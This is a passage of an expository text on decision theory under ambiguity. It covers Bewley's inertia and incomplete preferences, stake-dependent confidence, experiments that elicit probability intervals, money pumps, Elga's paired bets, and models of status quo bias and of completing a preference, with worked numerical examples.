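His example is an urn of black and white balls in unknown proportions. Someone whose utility is linear in money has seen fifteen draws, nine of them black. Bet f wins $15 on black and loses $10 on white, so it is favourable if the probability of black is above 0.4. Bet g wins $1.5 million on black and loses $1 million on white. Hill thinks she could reasonably prefer f to not betting, yet be unable to compare g with not betting. The draws are just enough to reject a probability of 0.4 in a statistical test at the 10% level, and she might want stronger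 evidence before she risks a million dollars. Bewley's rule doesn't allow this, because g is f with the stakes multiplied by 100,000.

Hill replaces the single set with a nested family of sets, in which larger sets correspond to greater confidence. A function D assigns one of these sets to each pair of acts, and pairs with higher stakes get larger sets. The rule is then

f is at least as good as g if and only if E_π[f] ≥ E_π[g] for every π in D(f, g).

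Suppose the probability of black ranges from 0.5 to 0.7 in the set for small stakes and from 0.35 to 0.8 in the set for large ones. Bet f has an expected gain of at least $2.50 under the first set, so she takes it. Under the second set, g could have an expected loss of $125,000, so she keeps what she has.

The family of sets represents her beliefs, and D represents how much confidence she demands before acting. Two people can therefore agree about the evidence and still differ in how readily they leave the status quo. In Bewley's model, a wide set could reflect either poor evidence or a cautious temperament, and we could not tell which from the person's choices.

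Hill doesn't settle on a way to measure the stakes, but the choice affects which bets she accepts. One of his candidates is the largest difference between the payoffs of the two acts in any state. By that measure, buying one more copy of f always involves stakes of $15, however many copies she already holds. A seller could therefore sell her copies one at a time until her holding equals g, which she would have refused as a single bet. Another candidate is the largest loss either act could bring. This grows with her holding, so the larger set of priors eventually applies and she stops buying.

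Faro's tolerances also make the stakes matter, but they can produce cycles of strict preference. Hill weakens transitivity and independence only by allowing preferences to be incomplete. When his decision maker has a preference, it is in the direction the standard axioms require, so her strict preferences never form a cycle.

### Measuring how incomplete someone's preferences are

Karni and Vierø measure the incompleteness of a person's beliefs about an event by her upper probability minus her lower probability. This number is easy to compare across people, but like the intervals in the three-state example, it can be the same at every event for two different sets of priors.

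A measure for pairs of acts avoids this problem. In *Incomplete Variational Preferences*, Chambers, Melkonyan and Quiggin (2017) compare acts f and g using two sure amounts. The first is the most a person would give up to exchange g for f. The second is the least that would have to be taken off f before she found g at least as good. If she follows the unanimity rule and payoffs are in utility, these are the lowest and highest expected values of f − g over her priors. When f is (3, −2, 1) and g is 0, they are 0.1 and 1.1. If the first amount is negative and the second positive, the acts are incomparable.

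The answers to the same questions can show that no set of priors fits. Chambers and colleagues describe an imaginary subject who holds (1, 1), cannot compare it with (0, 2), and finds (2, 0) at least as good as (1, 1). Moving from (0, 2) to (1, 1) changes the payoffs by (+1, −1), and so does moving from (1, 1) to (2, 0). If the payoffs are in utility, the unanimity rule requires her to find (1, 1) at least as good as (0, 2), but she cannot compare them. Bewley's model then cannot describe her incomplete preferences.

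Subjects also need a reason to report their intervals truthfully. In Karni and Vierø's scheme, a subject names two numbers, and the experimenter then draws a winning chance r at random. If r is below both numbers, she gets the ticket. If r is above both, she gets a lottery that wins with chance r. If r falls between them, she chooses later, but the prizes are slightly smaller. Someone who expects a passing impulse or new information to settle the choice does best by naming her lower and upper probabilities. Someone who would keep the ticket by default has no reason to accept smaller prizes in order to choose later, so she names her upper probability twice. The person Bewley describes would therefore report no gap, even though she has one. If the lottery were the default instead, she would name her lower probability twice, so an experimenter could recover her interval by running both versions.

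Abdellaoui, Colo and Hill (2026), in *Eliciting Multiple Prior Beliefs*, measure a subject's probability interval for an event by using urns whose contents are only partly known. The subject knows that at least a share r of the balls are red and at least a share b are blue. The experimenters look for an urn for which she is indifferent between betting on the event and betting on red, and between betting against the event and betting on blue. Her interval is then r to 1 − b. In three experiments, with bags of coloured chips and with natural quantities such as temperatures in Paris, most intervals had positive width, and they were narrower when subjects had more information. The method assumes that subjects can rank all these bets, so it measures the width of their intervals but doesn't show that their preferences are incomplete.

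The same limit applies to *Ever since Ellsberg* (2026), in which Dembo, Kariv and colleagues analysed how 154 subjects divided money among three assets, two of which had unknown odds. They scored each subject by how far they had to shrink her budgets before her choices fitted a theory, with 1 as a perfect fit. Only 28.6% of subjects scored above 0.9 for expected utility with equal probabilities, compared with 68.2% for a broad class of models that allows several priors. The broader class fits better partly because it is more flexible, and all its models assume complete preferences.

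Halevy, Walker-Jones and Zrill (2025), in *Difficult Decisions*, tested whether people's preferences are complete. Their subjects bet on which of two shapes was larger. For each bet, subjects stated the chance of winning that would make a lottery equally attractive, either as a single number or as an interval. They could also randomize between the two bets. A taste for hedging could explain some of these answers even if preferences are complete, so the experimenters worked out which combinations of answers no complete preference in a very general class could produce. One such combination is giving the interval 0.45 to 0.55 for both bets and then randomizing evenly between them. Many answers fitted a single prior. Those that did not were almost always inconsistent with maxmin and similar models, and often with every complete preference in the general class. Subjects also tended to take longer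 when they gave intervals, which suggests that they were not answering carelessly.

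## Fixing the status quo and keeping to it over time

A person who has written down her set of priors can work out which acts she prefers to the status quo only if she knows what the status quo is. For a single bet, the status quo is not betting. When she makes a series of decisions over years, she has to choose which of several possibilities to treat as the status quo, and some of these choices make her miss gains she could have had for certain.

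### Why a lifetime plan has no obvious status quo

Decision theorists usually treat a whole life as one large decision. At the beginning, a person draws a tree of everything that could happen and chooses an undominated plan for what to do at every point in it. Afterwards she only carries out the plan. She has no earlier plan when she chooses, so it is unclear what the status quo could be. Even if we picked one for her, such as never doing anything new, she would have no reason to consider only plans she prefers to it, because a plan that is incomparable with it may also be undominated.

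Bewley therefore presents inertia as an extra assumption. He calls a person rational if she does the best she can, using reason and the information she has, to further her own interests and values. Her behaviour must then serve her preferences where she has them, but not every choice has to express a preference. He rejects economists' common habit of inferring a preference from every choice, because it implies that people do what they want even when threatened with violence.

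To defend inertia, Bewley therefore only has to show that a person who stays put need not end up with a dominated plan. Whether she ends up with one depends on how new options become available to her, and his three versions of inertia differ on this point.

### Options that come as a surprise

In the first version, the person is following an undominated plan when something happens that she had left out of her tree or given a probability of zero. For example, a former colleague offers her a partnership in a new firm. Bewley assumes *maximality*, which means that she follows an undominated plan in every decision problem she faces. He also assumes *inertia*, which means that she changes her plan after a surprise only if the new plan *dominates* the old one, meaning she prefers it.

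In this version, the status quo is what she was planning to do, which may differ from what she has now. If she owns shares and was going to sell them next month, she accepts a new offer only if it is better than selling them, whether or not it is better than keeping them. The plan must also still be possible. If her landlord ends the lease, staying in the flat cannot be her status quo, and only maximality constrains her next choice. Once she adopts a new plan, it becomes the status quo the next time something unexpected happens.

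Bewley argues that assuming something has zero probability, when it then happens, is irrational only if the person had good reason to doubt the assumption. This defence covers fewer cases as surprises accumulate, because someone who has received three unexpected offers this year has good reason to expect a fourth.

### Options she expects

In the second version, the person foresees the new options and includes them in her lifetime plan, but she can still tell which ones are new at each date. Her total payoff is the sum of her payoffs from each date's options, and she can always ignore the new options, which adds nothing to the total. A plan has the *inertia property* if, whenever new options arrive, it either ignores them or dominates the otherwise identical plan that ignores them.

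Bewley notes that in some simple cases no undominated plan has this property. The opening example becomes such a case if the winning payoff is 1.4 and the stakes are doubled. The probability of state 1 is again between 0.4 and 0.6. The person knows that she can take the bet (2.8, −2) on Monday and the bet (−2, 2.8) on Tuesday. Whatever she does on Monday, Tuesday's bet adds between −0.08 and 0.88 to her expected utility, so under a plan with the inertia property she refuses it. Monday's bet then also adds between −0.08 and 0.88, so she refuses it too. But taking both bets pays 0.8 in either state, so the only plan with the inertia property is dominated.

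The difficulty arises because both bets depend on the same event. Bewley excludes such cases with an *independence assumption*, which has three parts:

- The payoffs from the new options of different dates are independent of one another.
- What the person knows when new options arrive is independent of their payoffs.
- Her use of one date's options does not change the payoffs from another's.

Independence needs a special definition when there are many priors. Two payoffs are independent if, for any distribution the set of priors allows for the first and any it allows for the second, the set contains a prior that gives the payoffs those distributions and makes the payoffs independent in the ordinary sense. The payoffs may still be dependent under other priors in the set.

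If the independence assumption holds and any two final states differ in some payoff (a technical condition), then some undominated plan has the inertia property (*Theorem 3*). The proof constructs such a plan by treating each date's options as a separate problem. If ignoring the options is undominated in that problem, the decision maker ignores them. Otherwise, the decision maker uses them in an undominated way that dominates ignoring them. The plan has the inertia property because the separate problems do not affect each other.

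Bewley uses the same kind of separation argument as in Theorem 1 to show that the combined plan is undominated. For each date's problem, he finds a prior under which no other use of the options is better. By independence, the set contains a joint prior that combines these priors. Since a plan's total is the sum of its parts, no other plan has a higher total under that joint prior, so no other plan can be better under every prior.

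We can check this with the two bets if Tuesday's bet instead depends on an unrelated event whose probability is also between 0.4 and 0.6. The set then contains a joint prior under which each bet has only a 0.4 chance of winning. Taking both bets is worth −0.16 under that prior, so refusing both is undominated.

Real decisions often violate the independence assumption, since a person's job, house and pension may all depend on the same local economy. Bewley thought that his conditions could be weakened but that some form of independence seemed necessary. His *Knightian Decision Theory, Part II. Intertemporal Problems* (1987) covers decisions over time. Its keywords include dynamic programming, the method of solving a long problem backwards from its last period. The method normally requires finding the best continuation at each point, but a person with incomplete preferences may have many undominated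 continuations and no best one.

### When nobody can plan for everything

Bewley's third version is for people who cannot foresee every option, and he thought it was probably the one to use in applications. If a person has not planned how to respond to a new option, she uses it only if she sees doing so as an improvement when she becomes aware of the option. Unlike the first version, this one covers offers she would have considered possible if she had thought about them.

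Bewley uses an example about insurance to show that ignoring unlikely offers sometimes does harm. A woman spends money in the first and last of three periods, and spending x gives her utility log(1 + x). In the last period she receives an income of either 3 or 5, and she believes that the probability of the low income is between 1/6 and 1/3. She can borrow without interest in the first period and repay the loan from her income. In the middle period, there is a small probability α that an insurer will offer to pay her 2 if her income is low, in return for her paying 1 if it is high.

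Suppose she ignores the possible offer and chooses the loan that is best when the probability of low income is 1/3. She borrows 2, which leaves her 1 to spend later if her income is low and 3 if it is high. At the margin, spending another unit now would raise her utility by 1/3, and repaying it would lower her expected utility by 1/3 × 1/2 + 2/3 × 1/4, which is also 1/3. Her plan is therefore undominated as long as she cannot get insurance.

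If the insurer then makes the offer, each unit of cover costs her half a unit when her income is high. At a probability of 1/6, a small unit of cover changes her expected utility by 1/6 × 1/2 − 5/6 × 1/4 × 1/2 = −1/48. At a probability of 1/3, the change is +1/12. Buying cover is incomparable with not buying it, so she doesn't buy.

If she had considered the offer at the start, she could have borrowed a small extra amount ε and planned to buy ε units of cover if the insurer offered it. With the cover, the insurance payment would repay the extra loan if her income was low, and she would have 1.5ε less to spend if it was high. The table shows the gain per unit of ε when ε is very small.

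| | Probability of low income 1/6 | Probability of low income 1/3 |
|---|---|---|
| Insurer makes the offer | +1/48 | +1/12 |
| Insurer makes no offer | +1/24 | 0 |

The average of the two rows, weighted by α and 1 − α, is positive at both probabilities and at every probability between them. So for any α above zero, however unlikely the offer, a small enough ε gives her a plan that is better under every prior, which means her original plan was dominated.

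The result depends on her having chosen the best loan for the highest probability in her range. Borrowing slightly more loses almost nothing under that prior and is a gain under all the others, so even a tiny benefit from insurance makes it better under every prior. If she had chosen the best loan for a lower probability, such as 1/4, borrowing more would have been worse under her higher probabilities, and she could have ignored a sufficiently unlikely offer. Bewley considered restricting people to plans that are best for a prior inside the set, but this can conflict with inertia. Sometimes the only undominated plan that a person prefers to the status quo is best for a prior near the edge.

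Bewley therefore defends the third version on the grounds that nobody can list everything that might happen in a lifetime. A powerful computer wouldn't help, because people lack the imagination to think of all the possibilities. He suggests that a sensible person would follow rules of thumb and replace one only when it leads to a dominated plan. She would change her mind less often and have fewer new options to consider. This defence is weaker than Theorem 3, which proves that inertia is compatible with an undominated plan under stated conditions. Anyone who relies on the third version should at least look for foreseeable offers that would interact with her present plans, as the insurance did with the loan.

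### Swapping in circles

The usual objection to incomplete preferences is that they expose a person to a *money pump*. In *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022), Gustafsson describes this as a situation in which someone pays for something she could have kept for free, even though she knew in advance which decisions she would face. He uses such situations to argue that certain preferences are irrational.

Suppose that state 1 has a probability between 0.4 and 0.6 and that a person who holds (10, 0) swaps freely among incomparable acts. A trader offers her (0, 10), and she takes it. He then offers her (9, 0). This swap would gain her 1.4 in expected utility if state 1 had a probability of 0.6 and lose her 2.4 if it had a probability of 0.4, so the two acts are incomparable and she swaps again. She now holds an act that pays 1 less in state 1 than the one she began with, and the same in state 2. Bales,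 Cohen and Handfield, in *Decision theory for agents with incomplete preferences*, add that she will pay a small sum to get (10, 0) back, since she prefers it to (9, 0), and the trader can then start again.

Inertia prevents this at the first step, because (0, 10) is not preferred to (10, 0). It also prevents every longer cycle of surprise offers. Each swap she accepts raises her expected utility under every prior, so she can never end up with an act worse than one she held before. If she foresees the offers, maximality prevents the loss instead. She might accept (0, 10) on the way to something else, but she would not choose a plan that ends at (9, 0) when she could keep (10, 0).

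Bales and colleagues mention two remedies that philosophers and economists have proposed: committing to a plan or taking past choices into account. A person who remembers giving up (10, 0) can refuse (9, 0) for that reason. She then avoids the money pump without relying on inertia, and she may still swap (10, 0) for (0, 10).

Inertia can also keep a person from reaching a better act when she must first accept an incomparable one, a problem that the other remedies may avoid. Suppose the same person starts with (9, 0). A trader offers her (0, 10) in exchange, and he will give (10, 0) only to someone who holds (0, 10). If she judges each offer by itself, she refuses the first and never receives the second. But if she knows about both, she prefers accepting them to keeping (9, 0), because she ends up with 10 instead of 9 in state 1.

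### Elga's two bets

A person who keeps the status quo also misses a gain when she is offered the paired bets separately and without warning, as in the opening example. No plan could have helped her there, because she had no reason to expect the second bet when she refused the first.

The case is harder to excuse when she knows both bets are coming. Elga (2010), in *Subjective Probabilities should be Sharp*, uses it to argue that perfectly rational people always have precise probabilities. His bet A loses $10 if some claim H is true, for example that it will rain tomorrow, and wins $15 if H is false. Bet B wins $15 if H is true and loses $10 if H is false. He tells her the terms of both bets in advance and offers B immediately after she decides about A. She cares only about money, with utility linear in dollars, and her opinion about H stays the same throughout.

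A Bayesian takes at least one of the bets, because she refuses A only if her probability for H is 0.6 or more, and in that case she wants B. Someone whose probabilities for H run from 0.1 to 0.8 finds each bet incomparable with not betting. If this person may refuse each bet, it seems they may refuse both and give up a certain $5. Elga finds this absurd, though he admits he has no further argument against someone who disagrees. The philosopher Isaac Levi disagreed. He held that a rational person need not use the same probability distribution in both choices.

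Bewley's surprise version gives a different result because the announcement creates a new decision problem in which the person can compare whole plans. The table shows each plan's expected gain in dollars at the two ends of her range.

| Plan | Probability of H 0.1 | Probability of H 0.8 | Compared with refusing both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take only A | 12.5 | −5 | incomparable |
| Take only B | −7.5 | 10 | incomparable |
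| Take both | 5 | 5 | preferred |

Refusing both bets is dominated, so maximality rules it out. Inertia rules out taking only one bet, because she does not prefer that to refusing both. She therefore plans to take both.

She still has to carry out the plan. After taking A, she can keep A alone or add B and be certain of $5, and these two outcomes are incomparable. If her status quo is what she holds, she refuses B. If she foresees this, she refuses A as well, because she doesn't prefer A alone to not betting, and she ends with nothing. If her status quo is the plan she has made, she takes B, because she doesn't prefer abandoning the plan to completing it. Planning ahead removes the loss only if she treats the plan as her status quo. The same is true in the insurance example. When the offer comes, buying the cover is incomparable with not buying it, and she buys it because she planned to.

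Elga rejects replies of this kind. He imagines Sally, who cares only about money and is very unsure whether it will rain. In one situation, she has refused bet A and is now considering bet B. In another, she was never offered A and is considering only B. Accepting or refusing B has the same consequences for her in both situations, so he argues that rationality cannot require her to accept it in only one of them. If breaking a plan does not bother her, he sees no more reason for a rule against breaking plans than for a rule against breaking mirrors. He makes the same objection to the suggestion that each refusal is rational but the two together are not.

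He also rejects two other ways of avoiding the loss. After refusing A, Sally could narrow her probabilities to between 0.6 and 0.8, and then she would want B. But she would be changing her opinion about the rain without any new evidence. By the same reasoning, putting on a raincoat would make her more confident of rain. Alternatively, she could always bet according to the midpoint of her range, 0.45. A ticket that pays $100 if H is true would then be worth exactly $45 to her, and Elga asks why anyone who accepts such a precise price should object to a precise probability.

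The dispute is about whether rationality applies to single choices or to plans. The answer makes no difference for a Bayesian here, because at least one of the two refusals is a mistake in itself, but someone with many priors can be criticised only for the pair. Elga's main premise is a judgement about the pair, while his argument about Sally considers only the last choice. Since inertia is not a requirement of rationality, a defender of Bewley can accept what Elga says about that choice and still hold that Sally should have made an undominated plan and would have done better to keep to it. Bradley and Steele (2014), in *Should subjective probabilities be sharp?*, also argue that Elga's assumptions are too strong and that people with imprecise probabilities can make reasonable sequences of decisions. Someone who is able to keep to her plans can use the rule without settling this dispute.

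She may take the first bet even if she isn't certain that the second will come. Suppose the bets are again (2.8, −2) and (−2, 2.8), and she knows that the second will follow the first with probability α, whichever state is true. The plan to take the first bet, and the second if it comes, has its lowest expected utility when state 1 has a probability of 0.4. This minimum is −0.08 + 0.88α, which is positive if α is above 1/11, so even a 10% chance of the second bet is enough to make her take the first.

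A person who follows maxmin does not need to commit to a plan in this case. Elga originally included maxmin among the rules that permit refusing both bets, but withdrew the claim in *Errata for Subjective probabilities should be sharp* (2012). If the maxmin person takes A, she will then want B, because B removes her risk of loss. She can foresee this, so she takes A to reach the certain $5. The erratum adds that maxmin sometimes requires people to pay to avoid relevant information.

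Complete preferences of this kind can also be money-pumped. Elga and Gustafsson (2026), in *Money pumps for agents who are ambiguity-averse or ambiguity-seeking*, consider someone who would rather bet on a coin landing heads than on the existence of extraterrestrial life, and would also rather bet against heads than against extraterrestrial life. They prove that if she learned whether the two claims have the same truth value, she would lose one of these preferences whatever the answer. They argue that someone who can foresee this will give up something she could have kept for free, and gain nothing in return. The proof assumes complete preferences, so it does not apply to Bewley's decision maker. If her probabilities for extraterrestrial life lie on both sides of one half, she finds these bets incomparable and has no preference to lose. For incomplete preferences, Elga and Gustafsson rely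 on Gustafsson's earlier work.

### How the starting point affects the outcome

People often keep what they have even when they would not have chosen it over the alternative. Behavioural economists usually explain this by assuming that a person's preferences change with her possessions. Mandler (2004), in *Status quo maintenance reconsidered*, objects that this treats her as a different person when she has different possessions. Many claims about her preferences then cannot be tested, and we cannot say whether a decision made her better or worse off. He proposes that her preferences stay the same but are incomplete. Keeping the status quo is then consistent with self-interest, and there is no reason to expect people to eventually stop doing this.

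With the acts from the money pump, someone who holds (9, 0) refuses to exchange it for (0, 10), and someone with the same priors who holds (0, 10) refuses to exchange it for (10, 0). An observer who took these refusals as preferences would conclude that (9, 0) is at least as good as (0, 10), which is at least as good as (10, 0). Yet anyone with these priors would exchange (9, 0) for (10, 0). The choices look intransitive, although they all follow from one set of priors and none of them makes anyone worse off. Mandler (2005) discusses such choices in *Incomplete preferences and rational intransitivity of choice*.

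In *The Rationality of Choice*, a chapter of his book *Economics without Preferences*, Mandler (2025) applies the idea to several kinds of behaviour that behavioural economists regard as irrational, such as demanding more money to give up a thing than one would pay to get it. He argues that people who cannot compare their options would endanger their other goals by choosing arbitrarily, and that keeping the status quo is the most obvious way to avoid this. He also claims that his theory is easier to refute than its rival, in which preferences can change with possessions, because a single set of judgements has to explain all of a person's choices over time. In the example, a person who holds (9, 0) and refuses (10, 0) would contradict his theory, whereas under the rival theory we could always say that she had become attached to (9, 0).

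Mandler's argument shows that a person who keeps the status quo never ends up worse off than she started, but the paired bets show that she can miss a certain gain. What she ends up with also depends on the order of the offers. Suppose she starts with a sure 3. If (10, 0) is offered first, she takes it, because its expected utility is at least 4, and then refuses (0, 10). If the offers come in the opposite order, she ends up with (0, 10).

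In *Sequential Choice with Incomplete Preferences*, Mu studies people who go through a list in this way, comparing each option with the one they hold and keeping the one they hold whenever the two are incomparable. He characterises all the patterns of choice that this procedure can produce and all the preferences that could produce a given pattern. A seller who knows a buyer's priors and controls the order of the list can often decide which of several undominated acts she ends up with. But he cannot use the order to make her worse off than she was at the start, as long as she gives up what she holds only for something she prefers.

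## Choosing from a menu when there is a default

When a buyer sees the whole list at once, instead of one item at a time, Bewley's rule may not determine which item to choose. It identifies the acts worth leaving the status quo for, but several of these may be incomparable with one another. The invented menu below has two states, and the probability p of state 1 again ranges from 0.4 to 0.6.

| Act | Value at p = 0.4 | Value at p = 0.55 | Value at p = 0.6 |
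|---|---|---|---|
| sure 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| sure 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| (10, 0) | 4 | 5.5 | 6 |
| (0, 10) | 6 | 4.5 | 4 |
| (20, −12) | 0.8 | 5.6 | 7.2 |
| (30, −24) | −2.4 | 5.7 | 8.4 |

Suppose the status quo is the sure 0. Inertia rules out (30, −24) because it is incomparable with the status quo. Maximality rules out the sure 3 because (10, 0) is better under every prior. That leaves (10, 0), (0, 10) and (20, −12). Each beats the status quo and no two are comparable, so Bewley's decision maker may choose any of them.

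### Beating the default on every criterion

Masatlioglu and Ok (2005), in *Rational choice with status quo bias*, proposed a model that always narrows the choice further. A person judges a finite set of options by several criteria, u₁ to u_k. If she has a default d, she discards every option that scores lower than d on any criterion, and then uses a single utility function to choose from the rest. Masatlioglu and Ok (2013), in *A Canonical Model of Choice with Initial Endowments*, later simplified the axioms and showed that the utility function can be the sum of the criteria. From a menu S she chooses the option x that maximises

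u₁(x) + … + u_k(x), subject to u_i(x) ≥ u_i(d) for every i.

Without a default, she maximises the same sum over the whole menu.

Each of Bewley's priors can serve as a criterion, with expected utility under that prior as the score. In the example, checking p = 0.4 and p = 0.6 is enough. Multiplying the scores at these priors by 1/4 and 3/4 respectively doesn't affect which acts pass, and it makes their sum equal to the expected utility at p = 0.55. Her choice from the menu then depends on the default as follows.

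| Default | Other acts that pass | Choice |
|---|---|---|
| none | no test applies | (30, −24) |
| sure 0 | sure 3, (10, 0), (0, 10), (20, −12) | (20, −12) |
| sure 3 | (10, 0), (0, 10) | (10, 0) |
| (10, 0) | none | (10, 0) |
| (0, 10) | none | (0, 10) |

The default affects her choice even when she leaves it. She chooses (20, −12) when the default is the sure 0, but (10, 0) when the default is the sure 3. She never chooses a dominated act. If another act on the menu beat her choice under every prior, that act would also pass the test against the default and have a higher sum, so she would have chosen it instead.

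Three axioms characterise the model:

- *Weak axiom of revealed preference.* If she chooses x from a menu, she still chooses x from any smaller menu that contains it and has the same default.
- *Strong status quo bias.* If she would leave x for y, she strictly prefers y when there is no default. If she chooses y from a menu when something else is the default, y would be her only choice from that menu if it were the default.
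- *Status quo irrelevance.* The default has no effect if she never insists on keeping it, whichever of the other options are available, and if with no default she would strictly prefer some option to it.

Masatlioglu and Ok illustrate status quo irrelevance with a person who has job offers in Boston and San Diego and would otherwise be homeless. Homelessness is so bad that it should not influence which job she takes. They admit that the axiom is less convincing if she already has a job in New York that she would give up for either offer, because living in a big East Coast city might affect how she compares the two offers. They cite an experiment by Masatlioglu and Uler in which 75% to 85% of subjects, depending on the treatment, satisfied the axiom.

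The model rules out one pattern that psychologists call an attraction effect, in which a person chooses x over y when z is the default and then exchanges x for y.

### When the default only limits what a person considers

The main model in Masatlioglu and Ok's 2013 paper allows this pattern. It replaces strong status quo bias with a weaker axiom about choices between two options, which requires only that making an option the default never counts against it. With a continuity condition for infinite sets of options, the axioms give a utility function U and, for each default d, a set Q(d) of options that the person is willing to consider:

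- with no default, she maximises U over the menu S;
- with default d, she maximises U over the options in S that belong to Q(d).

If Q(d) contains every alternative, she chooses as in the standard theory. If it contains only d, she always keeps d. Between these extremes, a larger Q(d) means less status quo bias.

The model places almost no restrictions on how Q(d) changes with d. For example, someone who rents a room in a city centre might consider only other homes in the centre. She moves to a flat there, and having more space leads her to consider houses in the suburbs. She then moves to a suburban house that was available all along. Under the criteria model, any home that passes the test against the flat would already have passed it against the room.

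She still cannot cycle from x to y to z and back to x unless she is indifferent among all three, because she never moves to an option with lower U.

The two models also differ over the *endowment effect*, the tendency to demand more money for a good than one would pay for it, even after allowing for differences in wealth. Suppose U gives a mug and a sum of money the same value. In the weaker model, a person may consider the money when she has the mug, and the mug when she has the money. Her buying and selling prices are then equal, although she may show status quo bias in other choices. In the criteria model, an option that passes the test always has strictly higher utility than the default, so she would consider neither trade, and the two prices differ. Bewley's buying and selling prices differ for a similar reason, except when all the priors agree about the ticket.

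### Preferences anchored at a reference point

Sagi (2006), in *Anchored preference relations*, treats the status quo as a reference point and starts from a separate preference for each one. His main condition is that a person who chooses one of two prospects, and whose choice then becomes her new reference point, should not wish she had chosen the other. Apesteguia and Ballester also let each choice become the next reference point, and ask when the resulting choices fit a collection of preferences.

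Sagi's condition conflicts with *loss aversion*, the usual explanation of status quo bias in behavioural economics, which holds that people give losses more weight than equal gains. Masatlioglu and Ok give an example using a form of the model that Tversky and Kahneman estimated. Gaining a mug is worth 1, gaining t dollars is worth t^0.8, and losses count double. Someone with nothing chooses a mug and $100, worth 40.81, over $103, worth 40.76. But once she has the mug and the $100, she exchanges them for the $103, because losing the mug counts as a loss of 2 and gaining $3 is worth 2.41. Each extra dollar gained is worth less than the one before, so the last $3 add only 0.95 when she measures from zero but 2.41 when she measures from $100. This difference outweighs her loss aversion. She would keep the mug if losing it counted as a loss of more than 2.41.

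Bewley's set of priors gives one rule that satisfies Sagi's condition. Given a status quo e, the rule ranks each act x by the minimum of E_π[x − e] over the priors. The status quo scores zero, so a person leaves it only for an act that is better under every prior, as Bewley requires. If she chooses x when y is also available, y cannot be better than x under every prior, because it would then have ranked higher. She therefore will not switch to y once x is the status quo.

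This rule chooses differently from the criteria model when several acts pass. From the status quo (5, 0), the lowest gain is 2 from moving to (10, 0) and 1 from moving to (0, 10), so she takes (10, 0). From (0, 5), the two gains are swapped and she takes (0, 10). In the criteria model, with p = 0.55 for the final choice, she takes (10, 0) from either starting point, because the default affects which acts pass but not how she ranks them.

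### Deriving the priors from status quo bias

The criteria model applies to options of any kind, and its axioms don't require the criteria to be expected utilities. Ortoleva (2010), in *Status quo bias, multiple priors and uncertainty aversion*, studies acts with uncertain payoffs. He starts from a person's preferences under each possible status quo and combines axioms on status quo bias with standard conditions on choice under uncertainty. Together these give a set of priors Π and a single prior ρ within it. The person leaves the status quo only for an act that is better under every prior in Π. She uses ρ to choose among such acts, and also to choose when she has no status quo. The table of choices above follows this rule, with a probability of 0.55 for state 1 under ρ.

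In this model, whether an act passes depends only on the differences between its payoffs and the default's. If payoffs are in utility, a person who refuses to exchange a sure 0 for (1.4, −1) must therefore also refuse to exchange a sure 5 for (6.4, 4). Masatlioglu and Ok's weaker model would allow her to accept the second exchange, because Q(d) could be larger at 5 than at 0.

Ortoleva also shows that having a status quo makes the person more averse to uncertainty. With no status quo, she takes (30, −24) from the menu, although it loses 24 in state 2. With a sure 3 as her status quo, she takes (10, 0), which loses nothing in either state.

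### Completing the preference instead

A person can also do without a default by settling on a complete preference that agrees with the unanimity rule wherever the rule ranks two acts. Gilboa, Maccheroni and colleagues (2010), in *Objective and Subjective Rationality in a Multiple Prior Model*, describe someone with both an incomplete and a complete preference. They call a choice *objectively rational* if she can convince others that she is right to make it, and *subjectively rational* if others cannot convince her that she is wrong. The incomplete preference contains the comparisons she can prove, and she uses the complete one when she has to choose.

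Both preferences are transitive, monotone and continuous. The objective preference satisfies independence and ranks all sure outcomes, so it follows the unanimity rule. The subjective preference is complete but satisfies independence only for mixtures with a sure outcome. Gilboa and colleagues defend this difference by pointing to hedging, which mixing with a sure outcome does not provide. Hedging also explained why maxmin violated independence earlier. Someone who knows nothing about two states may treat (1, 0) and (0, 1) as equally good, yet reasonably prefer an equal mixture of them, which pays a sure 1/2.

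Two more axioms connect the preferences:

- *Consistency.* If f is objectively at least as good as g, it is subjectively at least as good.
- *Caution.* If f is not objectively at least as good as a sure outcome x, then x is subjectively at least as good as f.

The theorem states that these axioms hold if and only if the same utility function and the same set of priors represent both preferences, the objective one by unanimity and the subjective one by maxmin. Consistency ensures that the maxmin rule uses only priors in the unanimity set, and caution ensures that it uses all of them.

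A slightly stronger form of caution, *default to certainty*, makes x strictly better than f in the same situation. With it, Gilboa and colleagues need only assume that the subjective preference is complete, transitive and continuous. Let x be the sure outcome that the person finds subjectively as good as f. Then f must be objectively at least as good as x, since otherwise x would be strictly better. So the utility of x is no higher than the lowest expected utility of f. If it were lower, there would be a better sure outcome y whose utility equalled that lowest value. Then f would be objectively at least as good as y, and y would be strictly better than x, so f would be better than x, which contradicts the choice of x. The subjective value of f is therefore its lowest expected utility.

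When two acts are objectively incomparable, Bewley's decision maker keeps what she has, whereas the maxmin decision maker chooses the sure act if there is one. They therefore agreed about single bets in the opening example when they started from 0, but could disagree once they held a bet. The same difference affects how they trade in markets. With a longer menu, they can choose differently even when the status quo is sure. From the sure 0 in the example, Ortoleva's rule selects (20, −12), while maxmin selects (10, 0) or (0, 10), each of which has a lowest expected value of 4.

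### Less cautious completions

Gilboa and colleagues acknowledge that many people find it unreasonable to judge acts by their worst case. Without the caution axiom, the maxmin rule can use a smaller set of priors than the unanimity rule. If the subjective preference also satisfies full independence, the smaller set contains a single prior, and the rule becomes expected utility maximization. Ortoleva's decision maker chooses this way when she has no status quo.

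Cerreia-Vioglio (2016), in *Objective rationality and uncertainty averse preferences*, keeps the whole set of priors but doesn't always use the worst one. His *weak caution* requires that for every sure outcome x there is a sure outcome y, at least as good as x, such that no act is subjectively better than y unless it is objectively at least as good as x. Under caution, y is x itself. He also replaces independence for mixtures with a sure outcome by independence for sure outcomes alone, assumes directly that hedging never makes the person worse off, and requires arbitrarily good and bad outcomes. The value of an act f is then

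the lowest value of G(E_p[f], p) over the priors p in the set,

where payoffs are in utility and the function G describes how strongly she reacts to uncertainty.

For example, G could add a penalty of 40(p − 0.5)² to the expected utility, which makes priors far from one half less likely to determine the minimum. With p from 0.4 to 0.6, the act (10, 0) is worth 4.4, compared with 4 under maxmin, so she keeps it rather than switch to a sure 4.2. The penalty adds at most 0.4, so y can be x plus 0.4. At a tenth of the stakes, (1, 0) is worth about 0.49, and she behaves almost like a Bayesian with a prior of one half. Cerreia-Vioglio shows that the generalisation depends on this sensitivity to stakes. If the person satisfied independence for all mixtures with a sure outcome, weak caution would imply caution, and the model would reduce to maxmin.

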